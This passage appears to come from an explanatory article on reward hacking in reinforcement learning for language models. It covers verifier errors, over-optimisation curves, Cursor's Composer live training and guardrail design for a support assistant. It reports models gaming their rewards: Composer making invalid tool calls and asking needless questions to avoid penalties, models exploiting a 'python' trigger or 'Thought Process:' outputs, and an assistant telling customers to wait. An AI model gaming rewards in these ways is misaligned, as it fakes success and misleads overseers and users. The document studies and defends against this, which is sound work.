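Some verifier errors do much less harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer, such as a word or a format. A model can learn to produce that word or format, but it can't learn to cause a random error.

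Random errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment in the review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of maths questions. A Qwen model's test score still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards, but a Llama model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed.

Systematic errors in a checker can be far worse than random ones. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The model trained with it was 0.6 per cent accurate, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained with an accurate checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trick earned and how often the model used it before training. Errors that occur naturally can have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues trained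 a model against a language-model judge that gave credit for openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs ended up as just the words "Thought Process:".

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple test that applies when the checker's errors are random. Let J be the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If J is positive, training makes correct answers more common, and a smaller J mainly slows this down; if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. For the support firm, J was 49 points (92 − 43) in the first audit and 35 points (92 − 57) in the second. Both are positive, so by this test the assistant should still be learning to solve problems.

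But the test assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. In the example, a reply that tells the customer to wait always passes, while one that solves her problem passes only 92 per cent of the time. The learning algorithm therefore tends to reinforce the first reply more than the second, even though J is positive on average. If the assistant told customers to wait whenever it couldn't solve their problem, all its failures would pass, and J would be −8 points.

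A verifier's error rate can also rise because the model gets better at writing. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no answer key that passed 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and 83 per cent from a stronger one. They warn that audits of a fixed set of answers may understate the problem during training, though they know of no study that has measured this directly. The closest evidence may be from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that the share of wrongly awarded credits grew when training with a weak grader. On medical questions, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

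There is also evidence that imperfect graders are often good enough. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of graders. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, gave results within one percentage point of those from the best grader tested. Grading 1,000 medical tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for one of the reference judges. But the team picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so a firm choosing a grader in advance might do less well.

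The same experiments show why an agreement score is not enough to choose a grader. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, both scored about 0.76 for agreement with the reference judges, where 1 is perfect. Training with Gemma as the grader worked well, but Qwen3 8B got worse when trained with itself as the grader. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on fixed answers does not measure the errors a grader makes as the model being trained changes. They did not establish why the Qwen3 run failed.

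### Over-optimisation curves

If a proxy is useful at first and misleading later, the true result should rise and then fall as optimisation continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's score as the true result and called it the gold reward. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed.

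They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If d is its square root, the gain in gold reward was approximately

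best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimising the proxy and β describes how quickly it fades. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies gave better results. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

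For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 4 answers gives a gain of 0.64, and choosing the best of 148 gives the maximum of 1. The best of 22,000 gives only 0.75, although its proxy score is higher.

If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their proxies must have had errors of another kind, probably including some that optimisation could exploit.

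They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward the model achieved at a given distance from that point, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was about half that of a quadratic curve. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a rise and fall in real training runs. With the weak grader, their medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still rising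 near the end, so watching it would not have revealed the peak. With a stronger grader, the HealthBench score kept improving until the last step.

The 2022 formulas do not clearly relate the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this gap. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

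where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can't be expected to help, because the data does not contain enough information to guide it. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M. A team could then allow about twice the divergence, but its best achievable gain would rise by only about 41 per cent.

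They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model as the truth. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gains, although for the smallest proxy the tests could not distinguish it from growth in proportion to log M. They have not tested the formula with human preferences or policy training. They also needed the gold reward to find each peak, and a firm doesn't have it. The result is about proxies learned from preferences, but the support firm's rule is fixed, so a longer log of silent conversations won't stop it from rewarding silence.

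### Training Composer on live use

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on what its users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company does this and two ways it went wrong. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. A simulated computer can be quite realistic, but the person giving the instructions is harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions.

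Software in the user's editor records how she responds to Composer's work and turns those responses into signals. Cursor's data pipelines pass them to the training system, which converts billions of tokens of recent interactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The company then runs the new version through evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, which means that the data comes from the current version of the model, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping.

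In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training increased the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. Delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The company did not publish the number of users or a margin of error.

The first failure involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work the user accepts receives a reward of 1 and rejected work receives −1. On a task that Composer has a 30 per cent chance of completing, a real attempt receives 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average. An invalid call avoids this penalty by removing the example from training. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered this,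 but they fixed it by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples. In the example above, an invalid call would now receive −1, which is worse than the average of −0.4 for a real attempt.

That penalty is less effective in long sessions, where one bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and uses the resulting change in the model's probabilities to correct that one step.

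In the second failure, Composer learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Some questions are useful because instructions can be ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

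### Whether real users make reward hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training, because a model can exploit any part of the path from data collection to reward. But they argue that it is "also harder for the model to get away with", because real users have work to do and will object to cheating, whereas a simulation just gives the model a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

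The last point is correct, but it assumes without evidence that users' objections will reach the reward or that somebody will look at them separately. They can correct the model only if one of these happens. In the first failure, the relevant sessions never reached training. In the second, the reward did not account for the work Composer had avoided, and the company found the problem through monitoring.

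The A/B results don't settle the question either. A course from Daily Dose of DS gives kept edits and dissatisfied messages as examples of the reward. If that is right, the test shows that training improved the measures it was optimising among real users, which is useful to know but isn't independent evidence that it served them better. Suppose, with invented figures, that Composer makes 900 edits for 1,000 requests and users keep 720 of them (80 per cent). A more cautious version makes 700 edits for the same requests and users keep 595 (85 per cent). The share kept is higher, but users get 125 fewer edits that they wanted.

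The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder test of the claim, because the real users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. But wider use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday.

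Real users can make some kinds of reward hacking hard to sustain if they notice the fault, dislike it and have a way to report it that does not depend on the reward. Programming is a favourable case because a user can often run the code at once, and Composer usually gets her response within an hour. But a security hole might not show up for months, and by then the model has already been rewarded for it. At five hours a cycle, a company can release 33 versions in a week. A support customer who has been told to wait ten days won't complain until after the seven-day rule has counted her conversation as a success.

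### Setting up the run

Before training, the firm should list every step between the customer's problem and the reward, and ask at each step how a reply could raise the reward without solving the problem. Both of Composer's failures involved a way to avoid being scored, so the list should include every case that the program does not score.

| Step | How the reward could rise without a solution | What to monitor |
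|---|---|---|
| The customer decides whether to write again | The assistant tells her to wait | Share of replies that mention a waiting time; messages after day seven |
| The log matches her new message to the old one | The assistant suggests using another address or the telephone | Contacts from customers the log cannot match |
| The assistant decides whether to hand over to staff | It ignores requests for a person | Unanswered requests for a person |
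| The server writes a closing event | Bad conversations end without one, so the metric excludes them | Share of conversations with no closing event |
| The program assigns rewards | It drops invalid or failed attempts | Number of attempts minus number of rewards |

The last column supplies the guardrail metrics. The firm does not optimise these, but it stops a change if one of them gets worse. Some should respond quickly. Messages after day seven are good evidence of the waiting trick, but on the first day the firm can already count replies that mention a waiting time. If the firm later adds a guardrail to the reward, it becomes part of the target, and the firm needs another way to check it.

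Guardrails also need limits that allow for random variation. Suppose the firm checks five guardrails at a time, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in about 23 per cent of these rounds. With a 1 per cent chance each, the figure falls to about 5 per cent.

Guardrails cover only the failures that somebody thought of, so the firm should also keep one richer measure out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues kept their reference panel's judgements out of the reward, but the panel used the same rubric as the training grader and so couldn't detect faults in the rubric. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. A withheld measure should therefore be a different kind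 of evidence from the target. For the support firm, that could be staff judgements based on the whole conversation, the payment records and a call to the customer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest a cheaper signal for when to stop. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In their four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It could reduce the cost of frequent grading, but it also depends on the rubric, so it can't replace an independent measure.

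Even a withheld measure loses some of its value if the firm uses it repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and staff judge 400 conversations from each. Each version's score has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the highest scorer will look about 4.5 points better than average by luck alone. Smaller samples increase the effect of luck. Verma describes an evaluation of 36 examples whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. The firm should judge a fresh sample from the version it chooses.

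The firm should repeat the audit after every large gain in the target, say five points. A random sample gives the new error rates, and staff should also read some conversations of the kinds that have recently started to pass, where new tricks are most likely. Saved training outputs can help uncover faults that an audit missed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used them to recheck the tests in a coding benchmark and found faults in 74 tasks that an earlier audit had passed. That audit typically had only 14 passing answers per task. If a fault affects one passing answer in 20, there is about an even chance that none of the 14 will show it.

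A repeated audit can become misleading as the model improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that check one part of a task. Suppose a reply succeeds only if both the refund amount and the explanation are right, and a program checks the amount perfectly. The firm's audit measures how often the program scores a successful reply above a failed one, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failed replies with the right amount, the result is 1 − q/2. When q is 20 per cent, the audit gives 0.90. Once the assistant has mastered amounts and q has risen to 90 per cent, the audit gives 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the program still checks amounts perfectly.

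A firm that responded by retraining the program could make it worse, because recent conversations would contain few wrong amounts to learn from. Retraining did this in some of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments. Their remedy is to audit each part on its own failures, here replies with the wrong amount, and to keep examples of those failures when updating the verifier. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calls periodic human feedback the standard remedy for over-optimisation of reward models but notes that it is costly and slow.

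Finally, before it sees any results, the firm should decide what will stop the run. A rule written in advance makes it harder to give encouraging figures more weight than testers' doubts, as OpenAI did. The support firm might adopt three rules.

1. If a guardrail crosses its limit, pause training until somebody has explained why.
2. If the measured rate has risen by five points since the last audit, release no further versions until staff have completed a new one.
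3. If the new audit's true rate is more than two standard errors below the corrected rate, go back to the last audited version.

In this case, the second rule would have paused releases at 80 per cent. The audit then estimated the true rate at 65 per cent, ten points below the corrected rate. The two rates have standard errors of 2.4 and 3.4 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(2.4² + 3.4²), about 4.2 points, and the gap is 2.4 times that. The third rule would have required the firm to return to the earlier version.

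The third rule could easily miss a gap half as large, and passing it does not show that the assistant has improved. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point rise in the true rate, the firm would need about 1,430 conversations in each audit, or roughly 240 hours of staff time at ten minutes per conversation. If it can't spare that time, it should train more cautiously between audits, for example by limiting how far the model may move from the last audited version.

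After training is stopped, the first things to check are the separate parts of the reward and the system's behaviour. Verma gives the same advice for when the reward rises and evaluation results fall. Here, staff would find the replies that tell customers to wait. The firm could block these replies with a filter and extend the window to 14 days, but an assistant trained on the new rule might learn to suggest waiting three weeks in words that the filter misses. The firm therefore needs to audit the new rule before training resumes.
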